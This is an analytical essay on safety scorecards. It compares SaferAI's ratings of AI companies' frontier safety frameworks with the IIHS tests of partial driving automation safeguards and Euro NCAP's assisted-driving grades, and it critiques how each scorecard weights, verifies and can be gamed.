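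Stelling and colleagues give three reasons for the change. A framework is a standing commitment, whereas a system card or a paper may describe something the company did once. Large companies publish more, so counting everything would favour them. System cards also differ in depth, even within one company, so they are hard to mark consistently. Their example for the first reason is open-ended red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find dangers nobody has thought of. Anthropic described doing this in 2022, but its framework doesn't mention it. SaferAI couldn't tell whether the practice had continued, and gave Anthropic 0.

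This is defensible, but it can hide commitments a company has made elsewhere. Since December 2025 Anthropic has also had a Frontier Compliance Framework, which SaferAI left out because the main policy was more comprehensive. According to the Future of Life Institute, the framework's March 2026 version defines the risks it covers with numbers, including more than 50 deaths from a single incident or a billion dollars in damage. California's SB 53 uses the same figures, so Anthropic may have copied them from the law. Still, a reader of SaferAI's table would not know that Anthropic had put any number on harm.

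A scorecard's scope also affects how companies rank. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by Zach Stein-Perlman last updated in September 2025, covers many safety practices beyond the frameworks. It gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent. FLI also grades Google DeepMind well above Meta, but SaferAI puts Meta ahead, 21 to 20.

Stelling and colleagues attribute this to differences in what each scorecard counts. Meta's framework is more explicit about how a model could lead to a disaster, and Meta scored 41 for this risk modelling, compared with 13 for Google DeepMind. Meta also gave more detail on monitoring for new dangers after release. Google DeepMind relied on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Its safety research and model cards help it on the other scorecards but earned it no points on this one.

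The explanation is correct but incomplete. Meta's lead is under one point before rounding, and the criterion on stated risk tolerance, where Meta got 75 and Google DeepMind 10, alone adds 1.5 points to it. If Google DeepMind had described the disasters it wants to prevent as clearly as Meta did, it would have finished ahead. SaferAI's figures are therefore weak evidence that Meta manages risk better than Google DeepMind, even in their written frameworks. The 15-point gap between the two companies on AI Lab Watch disappears when a rater reads only those frameworks.

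### Grok 4 and the missing model card

SaferAI acknowledges that it can't verify whether a company does what it has written, or whether the promised processes are any good. Its ratings may therefore be too low for a careful company that publishes little and too high for a careless one with a detailed policy. Outsiders can't tell which companies are careful without an independent audit. A company can also earn marks for hiring outside auditors who have too little expertise or independence to find problems.

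xAI is SaferAI's main example of a promise not kept. It published a draft framework in February 2025, released Grok 4 in July without the promised model card, and issued the final framework in August. According to Stelling and colleagues, who rely on AI Lab Watch for this, Grok 4's abilities in tests of cyberattack skills exceeded thresholds in the draft, and the final version no longer contained those thresholds. A reader who saw only the August document would find no sign that xAI had ever set a limit that its own model then passed.

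SaferAI slightly overstates the deletion when it writes that xAI removed its specific capability thresholds. The Future of Life Institute found that the August framework included numeric thresholds for biological and chemical risks and for loss of control. xAI cited other benchmarks without thresholds and said it planned to add more. It is hard to follow why SaferAI gave xAI 10 for quantitative thresholds but gave Amazon 25 for a threshold that Amazon could measure in trials but had not put a number on.

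The missing model card had no visible effect on the closest criterion, which is commitment to telling the public about the risks of a company's models. xAI scored 75, level with Anthropic and OpenAI, because its framework contained the commitment. xAI also came second of the twelve companies on risk culture, with 58 against Anthropic's 63. SaferAI based that score on xAI's description of its own culture, which is about the weakest evidence in the ratings. The description included a statement that xAI "seriously considers safety and security", a possible survey of employees, and protection for whistleblowers. FLI, which looked beyond the framework, found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

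### Promises that companies took back

SaferAI can at least compare successive versions of a framework. xAI and Google DeepMind both issued new versions while SaferAI was preparing its ratings, and SaferAI lowered several scores in both cases.

In its draft, xAI committed to let outside experts test its safeguards, but in August it wrote only that it "may" give vetted testers fuller versions of its publications. It also weakened its promise to notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency, writing instead that it "may" do so.

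Google DeepMind announced version 3.0 of its framework in September 2025 under the title "Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework". It did add some material. But where version 2.0 had defined one danger level as roughly doubling the 2020–2024 pace of AI research, version 3.0 refers to acceleration from "historical rates", with no figure. Three named safety councils became an "appropriate governance function". The company also gave itself permission to justify a release by how little risk it would add to what competitors were already causing. (SaferAI's summary of Google DeepMind still praises the three councils as best in class, apparently left over from the earlier version.)

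Anthropic and OpenAI had made similar changes earlier. Anthropic relaxed its requirement for security against insiders one week before releasing Claude Opus 4, which was subject to that requirement. OpenAI dropped safety drills and a team effort to look for unknown categories of risk, both of which would have raised its score.

SaferAI is cautious about drawing conclusions from changes to companies' commitments. A company may learn that an old commitment was badly designed, or strengthen its internal practice while simplifying the public text. SaferAI mostly objects that companies seldom explain the changes, so outsiders can't tell whether a company has corrected a commitment or backed away from it.

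Anthropic did explain its largest change. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next danger level. Version 3.0 of its policy, released on 24 February 2026, contains no unilateral promise to pause. Stelling and colleagues summarise part of the case for the change: flexibility is valuable while nobody knows which practices will work, and overly rigid commitments can distort risk assessment. The concern is presumably that staff have a reason not to find a danger if finding one automatically stops the company's work.

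The other argument for flexibility is competition. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has said that fixed thresholds could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if others go ahead with weaker safeguards. Anthropic's previous policy already allowed the company to lower its protections if a competitor had built an equally dangerous model without equivalent ones. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to act. This is reasonable for one company, but it would be alarming if they all did it, because each company that relaxes its standards gives the others a reason to follow.

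The Future of Life Institute (FLI) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as having weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. Anthropic and OpenAI have since said they would support an option to slow down, but only if several companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped together under terms everyone could verify. No company has offered to slow down first. Axios saw FLI's findings as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement.

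SaferAI's table still credits Anthropic for its old promise. SaferAI scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, from May 2025, and gave it 50 for its policy on halting development. If that mark fell to 0 and nothing else changed, Anthropic's overall score would drop by about 1.6 points and it would lose first place. OpenAI, Meta and xAI also got 50 for their policies on halting development. The equal marks are odd on a scale that is supposed to reward firm wording, because Meta had clearly committed to stop if its protections failed, while xAI had said only that it "may temporarily" shut a system down.

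### Marks for paperwork

A perfect policy on halting development would earn a company only 3.3 points out of 100, while having both a board risk committee and a management risk committee can earn it about 4.

Google DeepMind scored 0 for both committees, for having an executive risk officer, and for protecting staff who speak up. The best wording from other companies earned 90, 90, 75 and 90 on these four criteria. If Google DeepMind added a page with that wording to its framework, its total would rise by about five points under SaferAI's weights, and it would pass G42 for third place. It would deserve the rise if the new committees could stop a release, but it would get the same five points if they met twice a year and approved everything.

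G42's score raises a different concern because SaferAI helped write G42's framework, as SaferAI discloses several times. G42 beat the median in all four dimensions but scored only 24 overall, with 2 for its measures against misaligned models and 0 for naming who is responsible for each risk. However, its framework also earned the top marks for a management risk committee and for external audits. This could happen without cheating, because people who know what a rater is looking for can write a document that contains it. SaferAI could easily have addressed this concern by having a second rater with no connection to G42 score the framework. Leaving G42 out would not change the median and would lower the peer ceiling by only a point or two.

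SaferAI hopes that public scores will push companies to improve, and cites research on reputation in support. One of the four works it cites is a 1997 study of contraceptive use among Nigerian schoolchildren, which must be a referencing error. The other three titles concern corporate reputation, recruitment, and the naming and shaming of corporate offenders. These works are relevant, but they aren't evidence that a safety score has ever changed an AI company's conduct.

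SaferAI has a fair reply to the complaint that it grades documents and not behaviour. It chose practices that it thinks companies should commit to publicly, so a low score means that a company's framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. A company with excellent unwritten safeguards can abandon them at any time without breaking a commitment. Written commitments matter more now that California can fine a developer for violating its own framework. A judge or regulator will read the text, so the use of a word like "may" could decide the case.

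The same law gives companies a reason to keep their commitments vague. A precise commitment raises a company's SaferAI score, but the company can be fined for breaking it. Vague wording lowers the score by a few points and is nearly impossible to violate. SaferAI accepts that detailed commitments may expose companies to liability, but replies that frameworks are meant to hold companies accountable. The maximum fine of $1 million is tiny for companies of this size, but their lawyers will probably still prefer noncommittal wording such as "may".

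## The IIHS ratings of partial automation safeguards

IIHS tests a car's safeguards by having an employee behave like a negligent driver and recording how the car responds. IIHS's *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation* (2024), a 32-page protocol with ten numbered tests, describes the procedure. A carmaker can't improve its result with better wording, although IIHS still accepts the carmaker's statements on several points without checking them.

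### The tests

Most of the equipment is cheap. To test the camera that watches the driver, an engineer covers the lens with black foil, once before switching the automation on and once while it is running. The driver also wears a baseball cap draped with cheesecloth that hides the face but is thin enough to see through. With the lens or the face covered, the automation should not switch on, or should at least give an alert within five seconds. If it is already running, it should give an alert within ten seconds.

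The driver then looks down at the centre of the steering wheel, first moving only the eyes and then the whole head. To test whether the car detects busy hands, the driver looks ahead but holds a phone-sized foam block in front of the wheel. On cars that sense hands through the steering wheel, the driver repeats the test with an ankle weight of up to five pounds strapped to the wheel, to see whether the weight registers as hands. In each case the car has 15 seconds to give an alert.

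A system gets no credit for tracking the driver's eyes or head unless it passes both tests with the covered lens and at least one with the cheesecloth. The rule is sensible because otherwise a car could earn full marks for eye tracking that a driver could defeat with a piece of tape.

The most important test combines these lapses. The driver looks down, holds the block in both hands and ignores every warning. For the best grade, the car should give two kinds of alert, such as a chime and a light, within 10 seconds. Within 20 seconds it should add another kind, such as a vibration, or begin to slow down. By 35 seconds it should be slowing down whatever alerts it has given. It should also call for help, and keep the automation off until the driver has restarted the car. For an acceptable grade on attention reminders, the first two deadlines are 15 and 30 seconds.

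Other tests check whether the system keeps the driver involved. In one, the car stops behind another vehicle, which pulls away after two minutes. The car should wait for the driver before following. In a shorter version, the driver is looking down when the other vehicle leaves. In another test, the driver of the moving car steers to within 30 centimetres of the lane line, as if avoiding a pothole, and lets go after five seconds. Lane centring should stay on, because a system that switches off whenever the driver steers discourages drivers from steering.

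The last group covers seat belts, automatic emergency braking and lane departure systems. On a closed course, the driver tries to start the automation without a seat belt and, in another trial, unbuckles while it is running. The driver also turns off automatic braking before starting the automation, tries to turn it off mid-drive, and repeats both tests with the lane departure system. The automation should either stay off or turn these features back on, and it should prevent the driver from disabling them later.

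IIHS runs every test three times, except for a check on automated lane changes, and counts the worst result. Between most trials the driver gets out, locks the car, unlocks it and starts again. Counting the worst result is stricter than averaging, but three trials will often miss an infrequent failure. A system that fails to detect an inattentive driver one time in ten would pass all three trials 73 per cent of the time.

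### Turning results into a rating

IIHS grades each system in seven categories and converts the grades into demerits, which it adds up.

| Category | Poor | Marginal | Acceptable | Good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety features | 50 | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| Driver monitoring | 30 | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| Attention reminders | 30 | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| Emergency procedures | 30 | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| Cooperative steering | 10 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
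| Cruise control auto-resume | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Automated lane change | 5 | – | – | 0 |
| **Total for the overall rating** | 50 or more | 30–49 | 10–29 | 0–9 |

Suppose a system is rated good in every category except safety features, where it passes only three of the six tests. That earns it a poor rating in the category, which adds 50 demerits and makes the overall rating poor. Another system might be acceptable on driver monitoring (5 demerits), marginal on attention reminders (15), acceptable on emergency procedures (5) and poor on cooperative steering (10). Its total of 35 gives it a marginal rating. A system that doesn't monitor the driver, or never gives an alert, is rated poor overall whatever its total.

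The ratings give safety features heavy weight because belts and automatic braking have a record of preventing harm. In *Advanced driver assistance*, Alexandra Mueller, who led the development of the ratings, reports that automatic braking with a collision warning cuts rear-end crashes by half. However, few drivers turn it off. Among more than 2,000 cars that arrived at dealerships in 2023, it was on in 93 per cent. On most trips, a car that fails this part of the test will therefore behave the same as one that passes. The heavy penalty still seems fair to me, because a carmaker can probably avoid it with a small change to the software.

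IIHS's ratings page, *Partial automation safeguards*, lists "requirements" for a good rating, including that the driver must initiate or confirm every automated lane change. The demerit table doesn't make this a requirement, since a car that changed lanes by itself but did everything else perfectly would have 5 demerits and a good rating.

### How Super Cruise got a marginal rating

IIHS publishes a grade for each category but not the demerits, so readers have to work out the total themselves. General Motors' Super Cruise, tested in the 2023–24 GMC Sierra, was rated poor on driver monitoring (30 demerits), automated lane change (5) and cooperative steering (10). It was rated acceptable on auto-resume (1) and good on the other three categories. The total is 46 demerits, near the bottom of the marginal range.

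The 30 demerits for driver monitoring are puzzling because Super Cruise was rated good on attention reminders. In that test, it gave its alerts on time when the driver looked down with the block in both hands. Super Cruise allows hands-free driving, so it was probably responding to the driver's head or eyes. The most likely explanation for the demerits is the rule about covered cameras, though IIHS has not published the results of the individual trials. If Super Cruise failed to detect the foil even once in three trials, it lost all credit for tracking the driver's head and eyes.

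If that is right, the poor grade reflects how easily a determined driver could defeat the camera, and is little guide to how well the camera monitors an ordinary driver. Most car buyers would probably assume the grade measures ordinary monitoring. The Mercedes-Benz system in the same round has no driver-monitoring camera, yet it got a marginal grade for monitoring because it could detect when the driver's hands were off the wheel.

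### The March 2024 results

The first round covered 14 systems from nine brands. IIHS rated one acceptable, two marginal and eleven poor. The table gives IIHS's grades (G for good, A for acceptable, M for marginal, P for poor) and the demerits calculated from them.

| System and car | Driver monitoring | Attention reminders | Emergency procedures | Lane change | Auto-resume | Cooperative steering | Safety features | Demerits | Overall |
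|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexus Teammate (LS) | M | G | A | G | A | G | G | 21 | A |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist with Navi-link (Ariya) | M | A | M | G | G | G | A | 45 | M |
| GM Super Cruise (GMC Sierra) | P | G | G | P | A | P | G | 46 | M |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist 2.0 (Ariya) | P | A | M | G | G | G | G | 50 | P |
| BMW Active Driving Assistant Pro (X1) | M | P | A | G | P | G | A | 65 | P |
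| Ford Adaptive Cruise Control with Lane Centering (Mustang Mach-E) | A | G | M | G | G | G | P | 70 | P |
| Ford BlueCruise (Mustang Mach-E) | A | G | M | G | M | G | P | 73 | P |
| Mercedes-Benz Distronic with Steering Assist (C-Class) | M | P | A | G | G | G | P | 100 | P |
| Tesla Full Self-Driving Beta (Model 3) | P | A | A | P | P | P | P | 110 | P |
| Lexus Dynamic Radar Cruise Control with Lane Tracing (LS) | P | P | P | G | G | G | M | 120 | P |
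| Volvo Pilot Assist (S90) | P | P | M | G | G | G | P | 125 | P |
| Tesla Autopilot (Model 3) | P | P | A | G | P | P | P | 130 | P |
| Genesis Smart Cruise Control with Lane Following (G90) | P | P | P | G | G | G | P | 140 | P |
| Genesis Highway Driving Assist 2 (G90) | P | P | P | G | M | G | P | 143 | P |

Lexus Teammate, the only system rated acceptable, gave sound and light alerts after 4 seconds and began to slow the car after 16. Seven of the other systems did not give two kinds of alert within 15 seconds. The two Genesis systems took no emergency action no matter how long the driver ignored their alerts, and they failed all six safety feature tests.

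The overall ratings hide large differences at the bottom and exaggerate small ones near the cut-offs. Nissan's hands-free ProPILOT Assist 2.0 and the worse Genesis system are both rated poor, although the first has 50 demerits and the second has 143. ProPILOT Assist 2.0 missed a marginal rating by one demerit and would have earned it with one grade better on attention reminders. Nissan's hands-on system missed that better grade by about a second because its third kind of alert, a pulse of the brakes, came after roughly 21 seconds. IIHS gave no timings for the hands-free system.

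Ford's two systems were rated poor mainly because of their safety features. They had the best driver monitoring in the group, though neither detected that the driver's hands were busy. Without the 50 demerits for safety features, they would have had 20 and 23 demerits, close to Teammate's 21, and been rated acceptable. The other systems rated poor would still have been poor.

IIHS president David Harkey took some comfort from the fact that at least one system performed well in each category. A car that combined the best grade in every category would have only 5 demerits, for acceptable driver monitoring, and would get a good rating overall. Carmakers have therefore already built nearly everything that IIHS requires, although none has put it all in one car. The equivalent for AI developers, SaferAI's peer ceiling, is only 54 out of 100.

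### What the tests leave out

IIHS tests cars with inattentive drivers, but in easy conditions. The roads are flat and straight with clear lane lines, and the tests take place in daylight and light winds, without rain, snow or fog. When the car is heading towards the sun, the sun must be at least 15 degrees above the horizon. The driver takes off any sunglasses for the eye-tracking tests. These limits are reasonable, because a fair comparison needs stable conditions and IIHS staff are deliberately looking away from the road at 72 km/h or more. But a driver-facing camera probably has the most trouble at night, in low sun and with dark glasses, and the rating provides no evidence of how well it works in those conditions.

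The test driver also keeps looking down. Someone reading messages on a phone is more likely to look down for five seconds, glance at the road and look down again. If a car restarted its countdown at every glance, it could meet all the deadlines in the protocol and still let this driver continue for an hour. IIHS says it aims to reduce deliberate misuse and prolonged lapses, so it doesn't claim to cover shorter ones. But a carmaker that designed only to meet the protocol would have no reason to cover them.

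IIHS doesn't count false alarms, so a car that chimed constantly at attentive drivers would lose no marks. Mueller points out that drivers may disable safety features that annoy them. A carmaker could shorten its alert times to earn a better grade and end up with more drivers who ignore the alerts. IIHS could easily add a test for this, such as counting the warnings during an hour of normal driving.

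Even perfect monitoring of a driver's eyes and hands would not show whether the driver is paying attention. Mueller cites studies in which people who trusted the automation too much failed to intervene even though they saw the hazard coming. A driver-monitoring camera would not have detected a problem, because their eyes were on the road.

### What IIHS takes on trust

IIHS bases some of its grades on what the manufacturer tells it. For every car, it asks the manufacturer whether and how the system calls for help and locks out a driver who has ignored the alerts. It grades automated lane changes from the owner's manual, the manufacturer's answer or both, without running a trial. These parts of the test-based rating work like a disclosure-based scorecard.

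The emergency procedures can decide a rating. Super Cruise was the only system to get a good grade for them. That grade requires a system to slow the car, call for help and lock the driver out of the automation. If GM's account of the call and the lockout were wrong, the grade would drop to marginal, the total would rise from 46 to 61, and Super Cruise would be rated poor overall. Nothing suggests that the account is wrong, and a false one would be risky because any owner could discover it. An AI developer's customers, by contrast, cannot find out whether it ran the tests it describes. IIHS could check the lockout itself by trying to switch the automation back on after the driver takes over. Checking the call is more awkward because it may go to the emergency services.

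IIHS relies more heavily on manufacturers for geofenced systems, which work only on certain mapped roads. For these, the protocol requires "manufacturer verification" of the main attention test, both auto-resume tests and both seat belt tests. IIHS runs the seat belt tests, for example, on a closed course, where a system restricted to mapped motorways presumably won't switch on.

Together these tests can account for 95 of the 160 possible demerits. That is a worst case, because IIHS tries to test geofenced systems on the roads where they work. But its protocol doesn't define verification, so a reader can't tell whether the manufacturer has to send a video of the test or only an email.

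IIHS is much more explicit about some of its other ratings. *Verified manufacturer tests* (2024), a policy IIHS has since replaced, let established carmakers run certain crash and braking tests themselves. For a crash test, they had to submit video, photographs, damage measurements and dummy sensor readings. A company with no IIHS record could submit only one kind of test, and only after its car had done well in a related test that IIHS ran. Outsiders couldn't check the evidence because IIHS destroyed the detailed data after settling the rating. The safeguard tests were not on the list of tests that manufacturers could run. Requiring similar evidence for geofenced systems would be a clear improvement.

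A manufacturer might also influence a rating through the choice of car. According to IIHS's *About our tests*, IIHS buys cars for crash tests from dealers, as an ordinary customer would. This makes it hard for a manufacturer to supply a specially prepared car. If a manufacturer asks for a test outside the regular schedule, it reimburses IIHS for the car.

The same rule probably applies to the safeguard tests, though IIHS doesn't say so. When it announced the programme, IIHS warned that supply problems in the car industry were making test vehicles hard to obtain. The version of the model can also matter. IIHS usually crash-tests a typically equipped car, but often uses more expensive versions to test headlights and automatic braking (*Test Vehicle Selection*, 2021).

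Buying a car anonymously offers less protection when the result depends on software. IIHS installs the newest software before testing and follows the manufacturer's advice on how far the car must be driven before the system is ready. So the manufacturer writes the software being tested and may know a test is coming.

### Ratings that go out of date

A safeguard rating applies to one model with one version of its software. IIHS tested both Tesla systems with version 2023.7.10. Tesla issued a recall in December 2023, three months before IIHS published the ratings, so the ratings already described older software when they were published. IIHS acknowledged this and said it might adjust some ratings because of software updates.

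No adjustment seems to have followed. The March 2024 round appears to be the only one so far, with no retests. In January 2026 IIHS's ratings page still listed the same 14 systems, with Tesla's on version 2023.7.10. IIHS's news from May to October 2026 included no new safeguard ratings. The protocol has not changed either. IIHS's *Test protocols and technical information* still listed Version I in February 2026, although IIHS had revised several of its crash test protocols in the meantime.

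IIHS has changed its published requirements for a good rating without changing the test protocol. When the ratings came out, one requirement was that the automation must not work with the seat belt unfastened. The list on the ratings page in January 2026 omits that requirement and adds that the automation must not work above 80 mph (129 km/h). The protocol, still Version I, contains no such speed test. IIHS may be preparing a new version, but for now a carmaker that reads both the ratings page and the protocol can't be sure what a good rating requires.

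The age of these ratings matters more than it would for a crash test, because software updates can change a car's safeguards after it leaves the factory, while its structure stays the same. An update could have moved ProPILOT Assist 2.0 from poor to marginal within weeks of the ratings. An update can also weaken a safeguard, such as by giving drivers more time before the first alert, and IIHS might not find out unless it tested the car again. Someone buying a used Model 3 today learns from the table how the car behaved in 2023. SaferAI's scores have the same problem, since companies can replace a safety framework as easily as software, but a rater can at least download the new framework for free.

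Carmakers also have little to lose by ignoring the safeguard ratings. The criteria for IIHS's Top Safety Pick awards cover crash protection, headlights and automatic braking, but not safeguards (IIHS, 2026). The Ford Mustang Mach-E and the Mercedes-Benz C-Class both won an award for 2026, although earlier model years of both had poor safeguard ratings. The redesigned Tesla Model Y won the higher award, Top Safety Pick+, in September. IIHS's *Two additional models garner Top Safety Pick+ awards* (2026) lists the car's results in eight evaluations, none of which covers safeguards. Companies would have a much stronger reason to improve their safeguards if cars with partial automation needed an acceptable safeguard rating to win an award.

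### What a good grade would mean

IIHS doubts that partial automation improves safety, based on insurance claims and police reports. Studies of the claims gave mixed results, and the police reports showed no reduction in crashes compared with cars from the same makers that had only crash avoidance features, such as automatic braking. In June 2026, Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work* quoted Jessica Jermakian, who heads vehicle research at IIHS, on adaptive cruise control and lane centring: "We don't see a benefit from that type of technology."

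The data can't rule out a benefit. IIHS explains that neither the claims nor the police reports record whether the automation was on when the car crashed. The claims don't record the type of road either, so a benefit on motorways could be hidden by thousands of minor collisions in town. But even if automation drove every mile on American interstates without a crash, road deaths would fall by only 17 per cent and injuries by 9 per cent, according to an IIHS estimate that Mueller cites. Federal investigators have also linked misuse of these systems to several fatal crashes.

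A good safeguard grade would mean that a car makes it harder to misuse partial automation, a feature whose value is unproven, but not that the driver is safer with the automation on than off. A car without partial automation gets no safeguard rating, so a buyer looking for the best grade might overlook that such a car may be just as safe.

No one has shown that cars with better safeguard ratings crash less. IIHS has such evidence for its crash tests and for automatic braking, where better-rated systems are associated with larger reductions in insurance claims. The safeguard ratings offer little to compare because only one system is rated acceptable and none is rated good. The more lasting obstacle is that IIHS doesn't know when drivers use the automation. Waymo chooses to publish how far its driverless taxis drive, so IIHS could compare them with human drivers, and it found that the taxis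 had 81 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile. To find out whether the safeguards prevent crashes, IIHS would need similar records of when owners had partial automation switched on, and it would probably have to get them from the carmakers.

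## Euro NCAP's assisted driving grades

Besides a car's safeguards, Euro NCAP grades how well the car steers, brakes, follows speed limits, and responds when a sensor fails or the driver falls asleep. It also scores the carmaker's advertising and handbook. The current rules are in version 1.2 of Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026), which covers systems for motorways and main roads between towns.

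### The balance principle

A car can earn up to 100 points in each of three areas.

| Area | What it covers | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Driver engagement | Consumer information (name, marketing, quick start guide, handbook) | 25 |
| | System status (displays and signals showing what the automation is doing) | 25 |
| | Driver monitoring | 25 |
| | Driving collaboration (how the car responds when the driver steers) | 25 |
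| Vehicle assistance | Speed assistance | 25 |
| | Adaptive cruise control | 45 |
| | Steering assistance | 30 |
| Safety backup | Blocked sensors | 25 |
| | Sleeping or unresponsive driver | 25 |
| | Collision avoidance | 50 |

Euro NCAP doesn't add up all three. It takes the lower of driver engagement and vehicle assistance, calls the result assistance competence, and adds safety backup:

score = min(driver engagement, vehicle assistance) + safety backup

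The maximum score is therefore 200 points. A car needs 160 for Very Good, 140 for Good, 120 for Moderate and 100 for Entry, the lowest grade.

Strong assistance can lead a driver to stop watching the road, so Euro NCAP gives it full credit only if the car is equally good at keeping the driver engaged. Euro NCAP calls this the balance principle.

Under Euro NCAP's formula, a car with 30 points for engagement and 95 for assistance gets the same score, 30, as a car with 30 points for each. If strong assistance makes an inattentive driver more dangerous, the first car should score lower.

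Safety backup can also make up for weak engagement. With perfect backup, a car with 60 points for engagement can still be graded Very Good, and one with no points for engagement could in theory reach Entry. This is partly reasonable because inattention is less dangerous in a car that brakes by itself and stops when its driver passes out. But the backup tests cover a limited set of situations, and an attentive driver is supposed to handle the rest.

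### Autopilot and the Macan

In June 2025 Euro NCAP graded four cars Very Good, two Good and three Moderate, according to its *Kia, Porsche, Renault, and Toyota raise the standard for Assisted Driving systems* (2025). It used an earlier protocol that divided some points differently, but all nine grades fit the current cut-offs. The table compares one of the Moderate systems with the best of the Very Good ones, using Euro NCAP's datasheets *Tesla Model S Autopilot* (2025) and *Porsche Macan Porsche InnoDrive with active Lane Keeping* (2025).

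| | Tesla Model S | Porsche Macan |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer information | 10.0 | 25.0 |
| System status | 14.9 | 25.0 |
| Driver monitoring | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| Driving collaboration | 1.0 | 25.0 |
| **Driver engagement** | 30.9 | 85.0 |
| **Vehicle assistance** | 96.1 | 87.0 |
| **Assistance competence** (the lower of the two) | 30.9 | 85.0 |
| **Safety backup** | 94.8 | 92.8 |
| **Total out of 200** | 125.7 | 177.8 |
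| **Grade** | Moderate | Very Good |

Without the balance principle, Autopilot would have outscored the Porsche system by 190.9 to 179.8. It earned full points for cruise control and steering, and it stayed in the centre of its lane through an S-shaped bend at every speed tested. But it earned only a third of the points available for engagement, so the principle removed two thirds of its assistance score.

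The widest gap is in driving collaboration. In the current version of the main test, the car travels at 72 km/h in a lane 3.5 metres wide. The laboratory turns the steering wheel smoothly, as if to avoid a pothole, until the car is about 15 centimetres from the lane line. It compares the force needed with the steering assistance on and off, and checks that the assistance continues throughout. The Macan blended its own steering with the driver's, while Autopilot resisted the driver and then, according to Euro NCAP's web page, switched off. One line of the Tesla datasheet lists the system as continuing to assist, but the score of 1 out of 25 fits the web page's account. IIHS had also rated Autopilot poor for cooperative steering, in an older Model 3.

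Autopilot did better at checking that the driver's hands were on the wheel, and it locked out drivers who ignored repeated warnings. The Model S has a camera inside the cabin, but Tesla did not use it to monitor the driver. The car also did not display the system's status in the driver's direct line of sight.

The MG ZS got the same Moderate grade as the Tesla, but it scored 65 per cent for assistance competence and 62 for safety backup, while the Tesla scored 30 and 94. A buyer who sees only the grade can't tell whether a car drives very well but does little to keep its driver involved, or is mediocre at everything, though Euro NCAP publishes both percentages beside the grade.

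### Why a name can lose points

Under the current protocol, a system can earn up to 10 points for its name. A name containing "assist" or a variant gets all 10. A name that suggests more automation than the system provides, with a word such as "auto", "pilot" or "self-drive", gets none. A name with neither kind of word gets 5. Porsche's InnoDrive with active Lane Keeping has neither, so it would lose 5 of the points it earned in 2025. Euro NCAP doesn't explain how to score a name with both, such as Volvo's Pilot Assist.

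Marketing is worth 5 points. Euro NCAP looks at television and radio advertisements, brochures and the carmaker's website, including the pages where customers choose options for a car. A carmaker loses all 5 points if it describes the system as self-driving or shows a driver with their hands off the wheel of a moving car. The handbook is worth another 5 points. It must explain how the system works, what its limits are, and that the driver must always stay engaged. The last 5 points are for a quick start guide, such as a short video, and 2 of these are given only if the guide plays on the car's screen.

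Tesla's handbook described Autopilot's limits correctly, but its promotional material suggested full automation. Euro NCAP called the name Autopilot "inappropriate", and Adriano Palao, a technical manager there, said that Tesla was misleading consumers "simply through its name and marketing". Euro NCAP also found in 2018 and 2020 that some cars promised "more than they could deliver", according to Advertiser.ie's *BMW iX3 tops latest Euro NCAP Highway Assist test*.

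Misleading marketing is a safety matter because partial automation is safe only if the driver knows they must keep watching. A driver who believes that the car drives itself has a reason to pick up a phone, whereas a misleading brochure about brakes doesn't change how well they work. Most drivers see the name and the advertisements long before they open the handbook, if they ever do. Palao claimed only that misleading names "could have potential safety implications", and Euro NCAP gives no estimate of how much a name changes what drivers do.

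FLI and SaferAI read documents as evidence of company behavior they can't observe. Euro NCAP reads advertisements because the advertisements themselves may put drivers at risk, so it can judge them from their content without taking anything on trust.

A carmaker can easily raise its grade through the points for consumer information, without changing the car. Tesla lost 15 of these points, which matches the current combined value of the name and marketing. If it had renamed Autopilot and corrected its marketing, its total would have risen from 125.7 to 140.7, just enough for Good. (If Euro NCAP rounds both percentages down before adding them, the total would be 139 and the grade would stay at Moderate.) I would not call this gaming if new buyers understood more accurately what the car can do, but people who already believe that their Tesla drives itself would probably not change their minds.

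A carmaker could also correct its marketing only for the assessment. Euro NCAP admits that it can't check every advertisement in every country. The 2025 datasheets link to one web page for each system, viewed on 27 May, eight days before the grades came out. The protocol doesn't require Euro NCAP to check again.

### Watching the driver

The current protocol sets much stricter standards for driver monitoring than the one used for the Tesla and the Macan. It gives up to 5 points to systems that reliably detect hands on the wheel, and systems that sense only its turning force no longer qualify. The other 20 points are for detecting distraction.

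Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) defines a long distraction as a single look away from the road of 3 to 4 seconds. Short distractions are repeated glances that add up to 10 seconds within a 30-second period, and phone use is a special case of these. The protocol also distinguishes "owl" movements, in which the driver turns their head, from "lizard" movements, in which only the eyes move. While the automation is on, a carmaker may delay the warning for a long distraction to about 4.5 seconds, except when the driver's attention is critical. Unlike the IIHS tests, these rules cover a driver who keeps glancing up from a text message.

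However, a car can be graded Very Good without most of these points. Suppose it has no camera facing the driver. It could still earn 5 points for detecting hands with a touch-sensitive wheel and full marks in the rest of driver engagement, for a total of 80. In safety backup it would miss 10 points for detecting sleep, but could earn the other 90. If its vehicle assistance also reached 80, it would have 170 points and a grade of Very Good, although it couldn't detect whether the driver was looking at the road. This is possible because Euro NCAP applies its balance principle between engagement and assistance but not within engagement, so points for a well-chosen name and good steering can make up for missing eye tracking.

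Euro NCAP has tried to deal with this through the star rating. Since January 2026, a car with assisted driving must earn at least half the points for driver monitoring and half the points for driving collaboration. Otherwise it gets none of the 25 points for driver monitoring in its star rating, even if the assisted driving system is an optional extra. Autopilot's 2025 scores of 5 and 1 would fall short on both. The Macan's system detected fatigue but not distraction, so it could earn at most 5 of the 25 points under the current rules and would fall short on monitoring. The rule gives carmakers a real incentive if their car has a good camera but doesn't use it fully during assisted driving. The incentive is weaker if the car has no camera, because it could earn only a few of the 25 points anyway.

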